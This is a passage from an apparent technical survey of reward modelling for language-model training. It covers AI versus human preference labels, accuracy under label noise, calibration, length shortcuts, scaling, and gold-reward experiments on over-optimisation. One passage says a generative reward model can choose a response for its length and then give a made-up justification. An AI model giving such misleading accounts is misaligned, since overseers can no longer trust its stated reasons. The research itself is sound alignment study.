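Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) ran a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They had a large language model label response pairs that people had already labelled, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then trained a policy against each reward model and asked people to judge the results.

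Language models often favour a response because it comes first, or because it comes second. To cancel this position bias, the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities for each response. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, a mild preference for A. Swapping can't remove a bias towards long or heavily formatted responses, because a response has the same length and formatting in either position.

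| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting policy | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting policy | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the AI-label policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

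The policies performed equally well even though the best AI labels disagreed with the human ones on 22% of the summary pairs and about 30% of the dialogue pairs. Lee and colleagues point out that people agree with one another on 73–77% of summary comparisons, so the AI's 78% agreement with human labels looks good. But they kept only the summary pairs on which annotators were highly confident, which probably made the AI's task easier.

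Agreement on summaries fell to 63% when the judge was as small as the policy, partly because smaller judges had a stronger position bias. Evaluators still preferred the policy trained on that judge's labels to the starting policy 68% of the time, and the difference from the larger judge's 71% could be chance. Adding eight worked examples to detailed instructions also reduced agreement, from 77% to 70%.

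The researchers also trained a policy without a reward model. During training, the small judge rated every response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Evaluators preferred this policy's summaries to those of a policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time, with judges of the same size. One possible reason is that a reward model becomes outdated as the policy's responses change. However, direct scoring requires running the judge throughout training, not just once for each pair in a dataset. Lambert describes a later extension of direct scoring, in which AI judges score responses against written rubrics in subjects where no program can check the answer.

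### UltraFeedback: four scores for every response

An AI judge can also score responses first and leave the comparisons for later. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built a large public dataset this way:

1. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets.
2. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17. They gave each model a guiding principle, also drawn at random, to make the responses more varied.
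3. They showed GPT-4 all four responses together, with a written description of what each score from 1 to 5 means. GPT-4 scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons.
4. They averaged the four scores. In any pair, the response with the higher average counts as preferred.

Here is an invented example:

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
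|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| S | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Four responses make six pairs. P and Q tie, which leaves five comparisons with a winner. The full dataset has 340,025 comparisons, or about 5.3 per instruction. Weighting the scores equally is a value judgment. P is more helpful and Q is more truthful, but they tie because a point of helpfulness counts the same as a point of truthfulness in the average. A developer who cares more about truthfulness can change the weights and derive new comparisons without running the judge again.

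Cui and colleagues chose models of different sizes from the same families, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models in a family write in a similar style but differ in quality, so a reward model can't easily score their responses by style instead of quality.

They also had GPT-4 give each response a single overall score, without seeing the other three responses. Replacing the averages with these scores in a reward model's training data lowered its accuracy on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons held out from training, from 65.2% to 62.0%. On three other test sets, the difference was at most one point. The drop may come from using one score instead of four or from judging responses separately, since the experiment changed both.

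### High agreement and shared mistakes

On 400 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 60% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with one another (55–58%). These figures look low because ties were allowed, so random answers would agree only 33% of the time. When Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the majority vote of three annotators, agreement rose to 69%, since a majority vote removes some individual noise.

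Similar averages can hide large disagreements between GPT-4 and the annotators on individual benchmarks. Across three benchmarks, the researchers' own policies had an average win rate of 67% according to GPT-4 and 64% according to the annotators, but GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower on one benchmark and 15 points higher on another.

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared several AI judges with several people while building a Chinese preference dataset from a catalogue of university subjects. The AI judges saw two responses at a time, because judges that scored responses separately often gave similar ones the same score. Each judge scored both responses for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scored them again with the order swapped. The response with the higher average score won.

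Three PhD students and six AI judges labelled the same 300 pairs:

| Who is compared | Range of agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% |
| Two AI judges | 90–96% |
| A person and an AI judge | 74–90% |

The three students agreed with the AI judges 78%, 87% and 83% of the time on average, so the result depends a good deal on which student is used as the standard. The comparison also favours the AI judges, because they all scored the same four qualities while the students only chose a winner or a tie.

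Consistent labels are easier for a reward model to learn. If annotators split 75 to 25 on every pair, no reward model can predict more than 75% of their individual votes on average, and it needs many votes to find the pattern. With an AI judge that always applies the same rule, accuracy has no such limit. But the reward model will also learn any bias toward length or formatting in that rule, and this will raise its measured accuracy if the test labels come from the same judge.

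Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, especially if they make the same mistakes. If two judges are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of pairs (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every pair and still be right only 90% of the time. Language models learn from overlapping text and often from one another's outputs, so they probably share some mistakes. A vote among six AI judges can therefore be less informative than a vote among six judges whose mistakes are unrelated.

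### Using human labels to guide AI ones

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, many with AI labels of uncertain quality. They used a small set of human-checked labels to decide which of the rest to trust.

The first stage covered about a million comparisons and ran for eight rounds:

1. Language models described each comparison: the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, and what a good response should contain.
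2. Annotators checked some of the comparisons. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers call the results gold labels.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled comparisons and tested it against the gold labels.
4. For each gold comparison it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar ones from the unchecked pool. For those it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose: four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.
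5. Several AI judges labelled the retrieved comparisons. Their prompt included similar gold comparisons as examples, and the researchers combined their answers.

The second stage required no further human work. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. They kept a comparison if its original label matched both this model's preference and that of either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million comparisons.

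The 14 million rejected comparisons were also useful. Adding rejected pairs with reversed labels to the training data raised an experimental reward model's average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

Several tests measured what the human labels contributed. In the first round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the full method scored 83.0, and a version without human guidance scored 74.5. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models at this scale, so better judges might narrow the gap.

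How much human annotators improved the score depended heavily on their tools. The starting score was 71.0, and annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written descriptions, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well.

Liu and colleagues also relabelled the gold comparisons in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the originals:

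| Who labelled | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

People using AI tools produced the original labels, which gives the combined methods an advantage. The bottom row mainly shows that AI judges can reproduce one team's decisions when given examples of them. This is still valuable to a developer who wants to apply a single standard to millions of comparisons.

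### Starting from the label

Judges make mistakes when two responses differ in many ways. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the judging step by deciding the label first. A language model writes one response, and the researchers choose whether the second should be better or worse. The model then rewrites the first response to match that label, picking a few qualities to improve or worsen.

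In one example, a Reddit user describes a police officer calling an expensive tow truck while the family was waiting for their own breakdown service. The first summary mentions the breakdown service. The deliberately worse one leaves it out, so a reader can't see why the family felt cheated. The summaries are otherwise almost identical, and the label is very likely to be correct.

The drawback is distribution shift, because a policy in training doesn't produce deliberately damaged responses. A reward model might learn to detect the damage instead of ordinary weaknesses. Shen and colleagues expect the method to work when the benefit of fewer wrong labels outweighs the harm from this shift. In their tests on three datasets with four starting models, it produced more accurate reward models than other ways of generating comparisons, including RLAIF.

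*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing labels and uses an AI model to supply the reasons for them. The aim is to train a generative reward model, which writes an analysis before its verdict. Such a model can learn to pick the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, and then give a made-up but more acceptable reason in its analysis.

To create training examples, a large model lists the differences between two responses, quotes the relevant passages, and marks each difference as material or not. It then writes criteria from this list without access to the responses, so it can't tailor them to favour one response. It then applies the criteria and picks the better response. The researchers withhold the dataset's label until the end, then discard the analysis if its choice disagrees with the label or if any quotation doesn't appear word for word in the responses.

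The dataset started with about 109,000 comparisons. The reward model was fine-tuned on 50,000 of the surviving analyses, then trained with reinforcement learning on 5,000 harder comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward only if it picked the right response, and the reward was larger if its reasons matched those in the reference analysis.

The filter removes many bad analyses, but also good ones when the dataset's label is wrong. If annotators preferred a response for its friendly tone, an analysis that treats tone as irrelevant may reach the opposite verdict and be filtered out. The remaining examples therefore overrepresent cases where the annotators and the large model agree.

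RightDiff's reward model, built from Qwen3-8B, scored 86.1 on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench. Its average of 81.1 was the highest in the RightDiff paper's comparison, which did not include Skywork-Reward-V2. Skywork's reward model built from Qwen3-8B scored 93.7 and 82.6, but it was trained on 26 million comparisons, compared with about 55,000 for RightDiff.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

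Most developers can use both human and AI labels. Anthropic's researchers divided the work by subject, with people judging helpfulness and AI judging harmlessness. Liu and colleagues divided it by difficulty, adding new labels for the kinds of comparison that their reward model got wrong.

Simply mixing human and AI labels doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues found no improvement over human labels alone. When Cui and colleagues added human-labelled datasets to UltraFeedback, accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on three test sets from the same sources as the added data. On WebGPT, which came from a different source, it rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The reward model seems to have learned from the human labels what particular groups of people liked, and this did not carry over to a new group.

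The case for human labels has weakened for questions with a right answer. In 2023, GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed about how well Cui and colleagues' policy did on reasoning tasks, and an expert who worked out the correct answers got results close to the annotators'. By 2025, Liu and colleagues found AI models more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, which the annotators often lacked the expertise to judge. A combination of their AI judges also scored higher than their best reward model on two benchmarks of correctness (89.6 to 87.2 and 87.8 to 83.4).

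Human labels add most when the goal is to capture people's opinions. On a benchmark of people's choices between chatbot responses, the order reversed, with the reward model leading 79.8 to 75.7. This fits the relabelling results, in which AI alone matched only 63% of the subjective labels.

They are also useful for measuring an AI judge's bias, such as the bias toward markdown in *Judging the Judges*. A developer who paid people to choose between plain and markdown versions of 400 responses would know how often people prefer markdown to within about 5 percentage points, enough to detect a bias of that size and correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent research that formalizes this idea, with guarantees for recovering human preferences from many biased AI labels and a few good human ones.

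Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting 50 cents per human label and 5 cents per AI label guided by human examples. At those prices, $50,000 buys either 100,000 human labels, or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels.

AI labels don't solve the problem of divided opinion either. Liu and colleagues' annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded any they could not decide. The researchers acknowledge that their guidelines may leave out minority preferences, and the AI judges that copied the annotators' decisions would leave them out too.

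## How well do reward models predict held-out preferences?

Researchers test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training. The model scores both responses in each comparison, and its held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the response the judge preferred gets the higher score. Random scoring gives 50%, so a model would reach 70% if it ranked 40% of the comparisons correctly and the rest at random.

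Reward models typically predict between 60% and 80% of held-out human preference labels correctly. Their accuracy depends on the quality of the reward model, how much the test comparisons differ from the training ones, and how reliable the test labels are.

### New pairs, prompts, annotators and datasets

The easiest test uses new pairs of responses to prompts that also appear in the training data. Memorised responses can inflate the score, so the Stanford researchers split their data by post.

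Overlapping pairs can also make a dataset look more informative than it is. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to each rate five AI-written hypotheses, based on the researchers' own papers, for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Five ranked hypotheses make ten pairs, but the order of the four neighbouring pairs determines the other six. When they trained the reward model on all ten pairs, it reached about 90% accuracy on the training data but less than 60% on the test data, so they kept only the neighbouring pairs.

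Preferences are harder to predict on new prompts, especially if the responses also come from a new source. Stiennon and colleagues set aside about 5% of their Reddit posts for validation. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with individual labellers on 70.8% of pairs in which both summaries came from a small model trained only to imitate human summaries. Agreement fell to 62.3% when both summaries came from the policy that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The labellers also found these pairs harder, and their agreement with one another fell from 68.6% to 60.4%.

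Testing a reward model on new labellers checks whether it has learned the habits of particular people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out labellers and 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. The drop is small, but all the labellers came from the same pool, so the test can't show how well the reward model would predict the preferences of users in general.

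A reward model's accuracy can be higher on new annotators' preferences if those annotators are more careful. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, trained on labellers' choices, agreed with the researchers on 78.0% of the pairs generated by the small model. The standard error is about 4 points, and the labellers had practised matching the researchers' judgment, so the higher figure is plausible.

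Accuracy varies most when reward models are tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. The reward model trained on Reddit summaries agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). But the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that scored 93.7 on RewardBench was close to chance on the scientists' ratings, scoring 49% for novelty, 53% for feasibility and 55% for probability. The 14-billion-parameter reward model that Bao and colleagues trained on such ratings scored between 57% and 68%, depending on the scientific field and the quality being rated.

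This is probably because people want much the same things from a news summary as from a Reddit summary, while a good chatbot response has little in common with a novel hypothesis. Transfer can fail within a single dataset for the same reason. Reward models that Bao and colleagues trained only on novelty scored 41–49% on feasibility, probably because scientists often find unusual ideas harder to test.

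### How label noise lowers the score

Suppose that in every test comparison there is one response that most judges would prefer. The reward model picks it with probability a. The test label names the wrong response with probability e, regardless of what the reward model picked. The reward model and the label then agree in two cases:

- Both name the response that most judges prefer, with probability a(1 − e).
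- Both name the other response, with probability (1 − a)e.

If a reward model identifies the truly preferred response with probability a, and each held-out label is wrong with independent probability e, the model's measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. If a = 0.90 and e = 0.25, this is 0.675 + 0.025, or 70%. A perfect reward model would score 75% on the same labels.

Noise also shrinks the measured differences between reward models. The measured score equals e + a(1 − 2e), so with e = 0.25, a 2-point improvement in a raises the score by only 1 point. In a test with 1,000 comparisons, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the estimate of a has a standard error of about 3 points.

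Noise in the training labels does less damage. If 75 of 100 labels favour response A, training with the Bradley–Terry loss still teaches the model to score A higher. A reward model can therefore agree with the majority more often than its individual training labels do.

Researchers can estimate e from how often two labellers agree, which under the same assumptions happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². On Stiennon and colleagues' pairs by the small model, labellers agreed 68.6% of the time, which gives e ≈ 0.20, so a perfect reward model would score about 80%. Their reward model scored 70.8%, which implies that it picked the majority's choice about 84% of the time, slightly more often than a single labeller. The two were also close when compared directly with the majority vote of several labellers, which single labellers matched on 74.4% of pairs and the reward model on 72.5%.

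This also explains how a reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Two labellers both make random errors, but a reward model always returns the same scores for the same pair, so only the label it is compared with is noisy. A reward model can therefore exceed the human agreement rate without judging better than a careful person.

The estimate helps interpret the fall to 62.3% on summaries from the trained policy. Labellers agreed less often on those pairs, which implies e ≈ 0.27. If the reward model had still picked the majority's choice 84% of the time, the noisier labels alone would have lowered its score to about 65.5%, which would account for about 5 of the 8.5 points lost. This calculation is rough because the agreement rate for those pairs has a standard error of 6 points.

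The formula fails when the reward model and the labels share a bias, such as one towards longer responses. In the same example, 25% of labels are wrong and the reward model is wrong on 10% of comparisons. If all the reward model's mistakes fall on comparisons where the label is also wrong, the model and the labels agree on 75% + 10% = 85% of comparisons instead of 70%.

Nor is every "wrong" label a mistake. Where people truly disagree, e includes everyone in the minority.

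### How often do people contradict themselves?

Labellers disagree both because they make careless mistakes and because their tastes differ. To measure the mistakes alone, researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice, and few datasets include such repeats.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two collections of ratings for cases where the same person had encountered similar prompts. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers measured similarity with a language model and counted a pair as inconsistent if the prompts were similar enough and the person's ratings differed by at least 15 points.

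By this measure, 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper gives two rates at the same similarity threshold, 19.9% of 683 pairs and 54.9% of 43,933 pairs.

In PRISM, the similarity threshold compares prompts, but people rate responses, so it can't establish that these people contradicted themselves. Someone who rates a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is consistent. In the larger set of pairs, the rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether the researchers required a similarity of 0.60 or identical prompts. That would happen if people were reacting to differences between responses, or if they were rating at random.

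Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller PRISM set had identical responses, and in 44 of those the responses also came from the same model. These 44 are real contradictions. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Eighteen of the 44 were greetings, thanks and similar small talk, which few people have strong opinions about. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many exact repeats received consistent ratings, so these cases can't be used to calculate an error rate.

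PluriHarms avoids the problem of differing responses, because people rated prompts rather than responses. However, the researchers had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.7 to find any pairs, and they found only seven. They judged that four of the seven differ in meaning. In one pair, for example, the first prompt is a question about how a school records and shares grades, and the second is about what personal details the school holds on its students. It makes sense that their average harm ratings differ (28 and 51).

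Each of the other three pairs contains the same request in different words. On these pairs, 29% of people gave ratings more than 15 points apart, and 17% more than 30 points apart. Two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor received average ratings of 80 and 65. Independent mistakes would not shift the group's average like this, so at least some of the inconsistency comes from the wording.

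Even a clean rate of this kind would not determine e, because a person's ratings can change without changing which response they prefer. Someone who rates response A 90 one day and 70 the next, and always rates B 40, prefers A both times. Measuring e directly would mean showing the same person the same pair of responses twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

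### Accuracy on noise-free labels

When a gold model supplies the labels, its choices are correct by definition, so the label error rate e is zero and a perfect reward model would score 100%.

Raychev and colleagues tested reward models on 1,000 pairs of Reddit stories. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model matched readers' votes on 79% of pairs. On the same pairs, a 4-billion-parameter reward model matched the gold model's choices 83.2% of the time, up from 60.0% before training. The smaller model scored higher because the gold model's choices are easier to predict than readers' votes. If its disagreements with the gold model are unrelated to the gold model's disagreements with the votes, it would match the votes on only about 69% of pairs (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21).

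Noise-free labels also make it easier to see the effect of distribution shift. Dai and colleagues collected responses that a policy produced during training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. They counted a policy's response as supported if, based on the reward model's training data, every token (a word or part of a word) was a possible continuation of the text before it.

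Their reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its ordinary test set, but on only 58.1% of the other pairs. Inconsistent labelling could explain part of the drop in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, but it can't explain this one. The policy also produced more unsupported responses as training went on, so the reward model's accuracy on the ordinary test set became a worse guide to its accuracy on the policy's responses.

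### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Reward model | Source of labels | Test comparisons | Accuracy | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7 billion parameters | Hired labellers | Reddit summaries by a small model | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| The same | Hired labellers | News summaries | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Bao and colleagues, 14 billion | Scientists | AI-written hypotheses | 57–68% | Not measured |
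| Raychev and colleagues, 32 billion | Reddit votes | Reddit stories | 79% | Not measured |
| Raychev and colleagues, 4 billion | Gold model | The same Reddit stories | 83.2% | Not applicable |
| Dai and colleagues | Gold model | Responses from policy training | 58.1–75.9% | Not applicable |

The highest possible score differs from row to row, and it is unknown for two of the human datasets. Bao and colleagues point out that their reward models beat a 61.0% agreement rate between human reviewers, but they calculated that rate from reviews of whole conference submissions. In their survey, scientists instead rated hypotheses based on their own papers, and the data can't show how often a second expert, or the same scientist a month later, would have made the same choice.

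Test sets also differ in how their makers chose the pairs. Raychev and colleagues' stories come from LitBench, which selects pairs partly by vote margin. This excludes many pairs with close votes, so a model that scores 79% on these pairs could score much lower on all pairs of stories.

The rule for ties can matter even more. Bao and colleagues asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate hypotheses one at a time, then checked whether it gave the higher rating to the one the scientist found more novel. It did so for only 30% of pairs, well below chance. The model often gave both hypotheses nearly identical ratings, and equal ratings produce no winner. When the researchers asked it to choose directly between the two, its accuracy was 53%.

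A fair ranking of reward models requires the same test for every model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, ran reward models from several developers on seven test sets. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series scored from 53% to 80%, depending on the test. That range is as wide as many of the gaps between scores that different papers report for different models.

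### Accuracy by strength of preference

A reward model does best when one response is clearly better. In 97% of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred a correct summary to one that swapped the people's roles. It preferred labellers' improved versions of summaries to the originals 84% of the time, compared with 86% for people who did not know which version had been edited. It predicted human preferences correctly for 71% of ordinary pairs of summaries written by the small model and 62% of pairs written by the trained policy.

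A reward model's overall accuracy depends on how many close pairs the test contains. Suppose a reward model picks the majority's choice 90% of the time. On 70% of the test pairs, labellers have a clear preference and 10% of the labels are wrong. The other 30% are close pairs, where labels are effectively random. The reward model scores 82% on the clear pairs and 50% on the close ones, or 72% overall. If the researchers remove the close pairs from the test, its score rises by about 10 points although the reward model hasn't changed.

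Wang and colleagues at Nvidia filtered comparisons of this kind out of HelpSteer2-Preference. The remaining 352 validation pairs are good for checking whether a reward model has learned clear preferences, but less suitable for predicting its accuracy on a strong policy's responses, which are often close in quality. With so few pairs, a score of 80% also has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

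Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy separately for slight and strong preferences, if annotators recorded them.

### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. A reward model is well calibrated if the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula calculates from the gap between the two scores match how often the labels agree with the model's ranking.

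Two reward models can have the same accuracy and very different calibration. Suppose both agree with 75% of labels. One always gives its choice a 75% chance, and its average loss is 0.56. The other always gives its choice a 99% chance, and its average loss is 1.16 because the loss is very large on the 25% of comparisons it gets wrong. This affects policy training, which uses the scores themselves and not just their order. An overconfident reward model gives large rewards for differences in quality that may be small or nonexistent.

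Label noise affects calibration too. A reward model's probabilities predict labels, including the mistaken ones. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a well-calibrated model should therefore never give a response more than a 75% chance of being labeled the better one, even when it has identified the majority's choice with certainty.

A reward model that is well calibrated on a held-out test may become miscalibrated once the policy's responses change. Accuracy on Dai and colleagues' unsupported responses was only 58%, so a reward model that remained 76% confident on them would be overconfident by 18 percentage points.

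### Length and other shortcuts

Comparing a reward model with a simple rule can show how much of the model's accuracy might come from a shortcut. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, always choosing the longer summary matched 54–57% of the labels. Their larger reward model scored 62–71% on the same pairs, so it had learned a good deal more than length. On datasets where annotators favour long responses more strongly, the rule would score higher, and the same model accuracy would be weaker evidence of learning beyond length.

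The reward model was still biased towards length. When an edit improved a summary by lengthening it, the reward model preferred the new version 89% of the time, the same rate as people. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the new version only 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people. An ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal this bias because its labels also tend to favour longer summaries.

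Tests with deliberately altered summaries can expose shortcuts that don't show up in an average score. The researchers took human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the altered version 66% of the time, probably because it had learned the phrase from the many Reddit posts that do ask for advice. The larger model did so only 26% of the time.

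But a larger model doesn't always help. In another test, reward models chose between two summaries of a post, one consisting of the post's title and the other of the same title written twice. The smaller model chose the single title 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%.

### More data and larger models

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the whole range, using eight times as much data raised accuracy by about 3 points, and using a model 80 times as large raised it by about 11.

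Label noise makes these gains look smaller than they are. With e ≈ 0.20, as estimated above, a measured gain of 1.1 points corresponds to a gain of about 1.8 points in how often the reward model picks the majority's choice. The noise also limits measured accuracy to about 80%, so the trend can't continue indefinitely.

Extra training data helps a reward model less if it reflects different preferences from the ones being predicted. Bao and colleagues compared a general model trained on ratings from every scientific field in their survey with one trained only on biologists' ratings. On biology, the biology model was more accurate for novelty (69% vs. 63%), feasibility (62% vs. 57%) and probability (67% vs. 64%), although it was trained on fewer ratings. In chemistry and medicine, where there was much less survey data, the general model was sometimes more accurate.

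The benefit of a larger model may also depend on whether the reward model is generative or scalar, meaning that it outputs only a number. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba report these average accuracies over their seven test sets:

| Model | 7–8 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar reward model of each size | 68.7% | – | 71.8% |
| RM-R1 (generative) | 57.6% | 70.4% | – |
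| RRM (generative) | 59.0% | 70.1% | – |
| RM-NLHF, their own (generative) | 64.8% | 73.0% | – |
| Starting model for the generative ones | 52.1% | 66.7% | – |

Scalar models were ahead at the smallest size, but the scalar model with 70 billion parameters scored only 3 points higher than the best one with 8 billion. The generative models gained 8 to 13 points when scaled up to 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative reward models benefit more from size.

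The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The scalar models come from different developers, who used different training data, so they differ in more than size. The generative models also started from a lower level and had more room to improve. Before any reward model training, their starting model already scored 14.6 points higher at the larger size, which is more than any of the finished reward models gained from size. Most of the larger generative models' advantage may therefore come from a better starting model. A proper test would be to train scalar and generative reward models of several sizes on the same comparisons, from the same family of starting models.

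A generative reward model's written reasoning also lets researchers check how often it picks the right response for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with the reasons human annotators wrote for the same pairs in HelpSteer3. They judged the critique flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from the smaller RM-R1.

These rates may be too high, since a critique can differ from the annotator's and still give a sound reason. But rewarding agreement with human reasons during training raised the smaller RM-NLHF model's average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.8%, with the same training data and settings.

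## How do experiments with a gold reward model work?

Human judgments are too expensive for most studies of over-optimisation. Suppose a team trains one policy against each of 10 reward models and evaluates each policy at 20 checkpoints. To measure every win rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point, the team needs about 2,500 judgments per checkpoint, or 500,000 in total. At about a dollar per judgment, the evaluation alone would cost about $500,000.

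Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a gold reward model to label the comparisons that trained a smaller proxy reward model. They then optimised a policy against the proxy and used the gold model to check whether the outputs were really improving. The proxy imitates the gold model imperfectly, much as an ordinary reward model imitates people. However, they warn that their results may not transfer to real settings.

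### The experiment step by step

1. Choose the gold model. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT.
2. Label comparisons. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled them without noise. The researchers held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons.
3. Train the proxies. These ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two even smaller models because their accuracy was close to chance.
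4. Optimise against a proxy. The researchers used either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. In most experiments, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters.
5. Score every stage with both reward models. The researchers shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

For best-of-n sampling, the researchers drew one large pool of responses and calculated the winner's average gold score over all subsets of n responses, so they did not need new responses for every value of n.

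With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the initial policy and the optimised one. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. After trying several formulas, they settled on these two for the gold score R:

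- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains per unit of distance at first, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the score there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score there is βe^(α/β − 1).

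For example, in best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first 16 samples give 90% of the possible gain. Going from 147 samples to 1,000 takes about seven times as much compute and makes the result slightly worse. Under the formula, the score falls back to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples to reach.

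For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the score reaches its peak of 0.90 at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148, which is 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. For best-of-n sampling, the corresponding ratio is 4. Neither ratio depends on α or β.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably does not hold at the very start of training. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score with either method.

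KL divergence, the horizontal axis, is also a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. Reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

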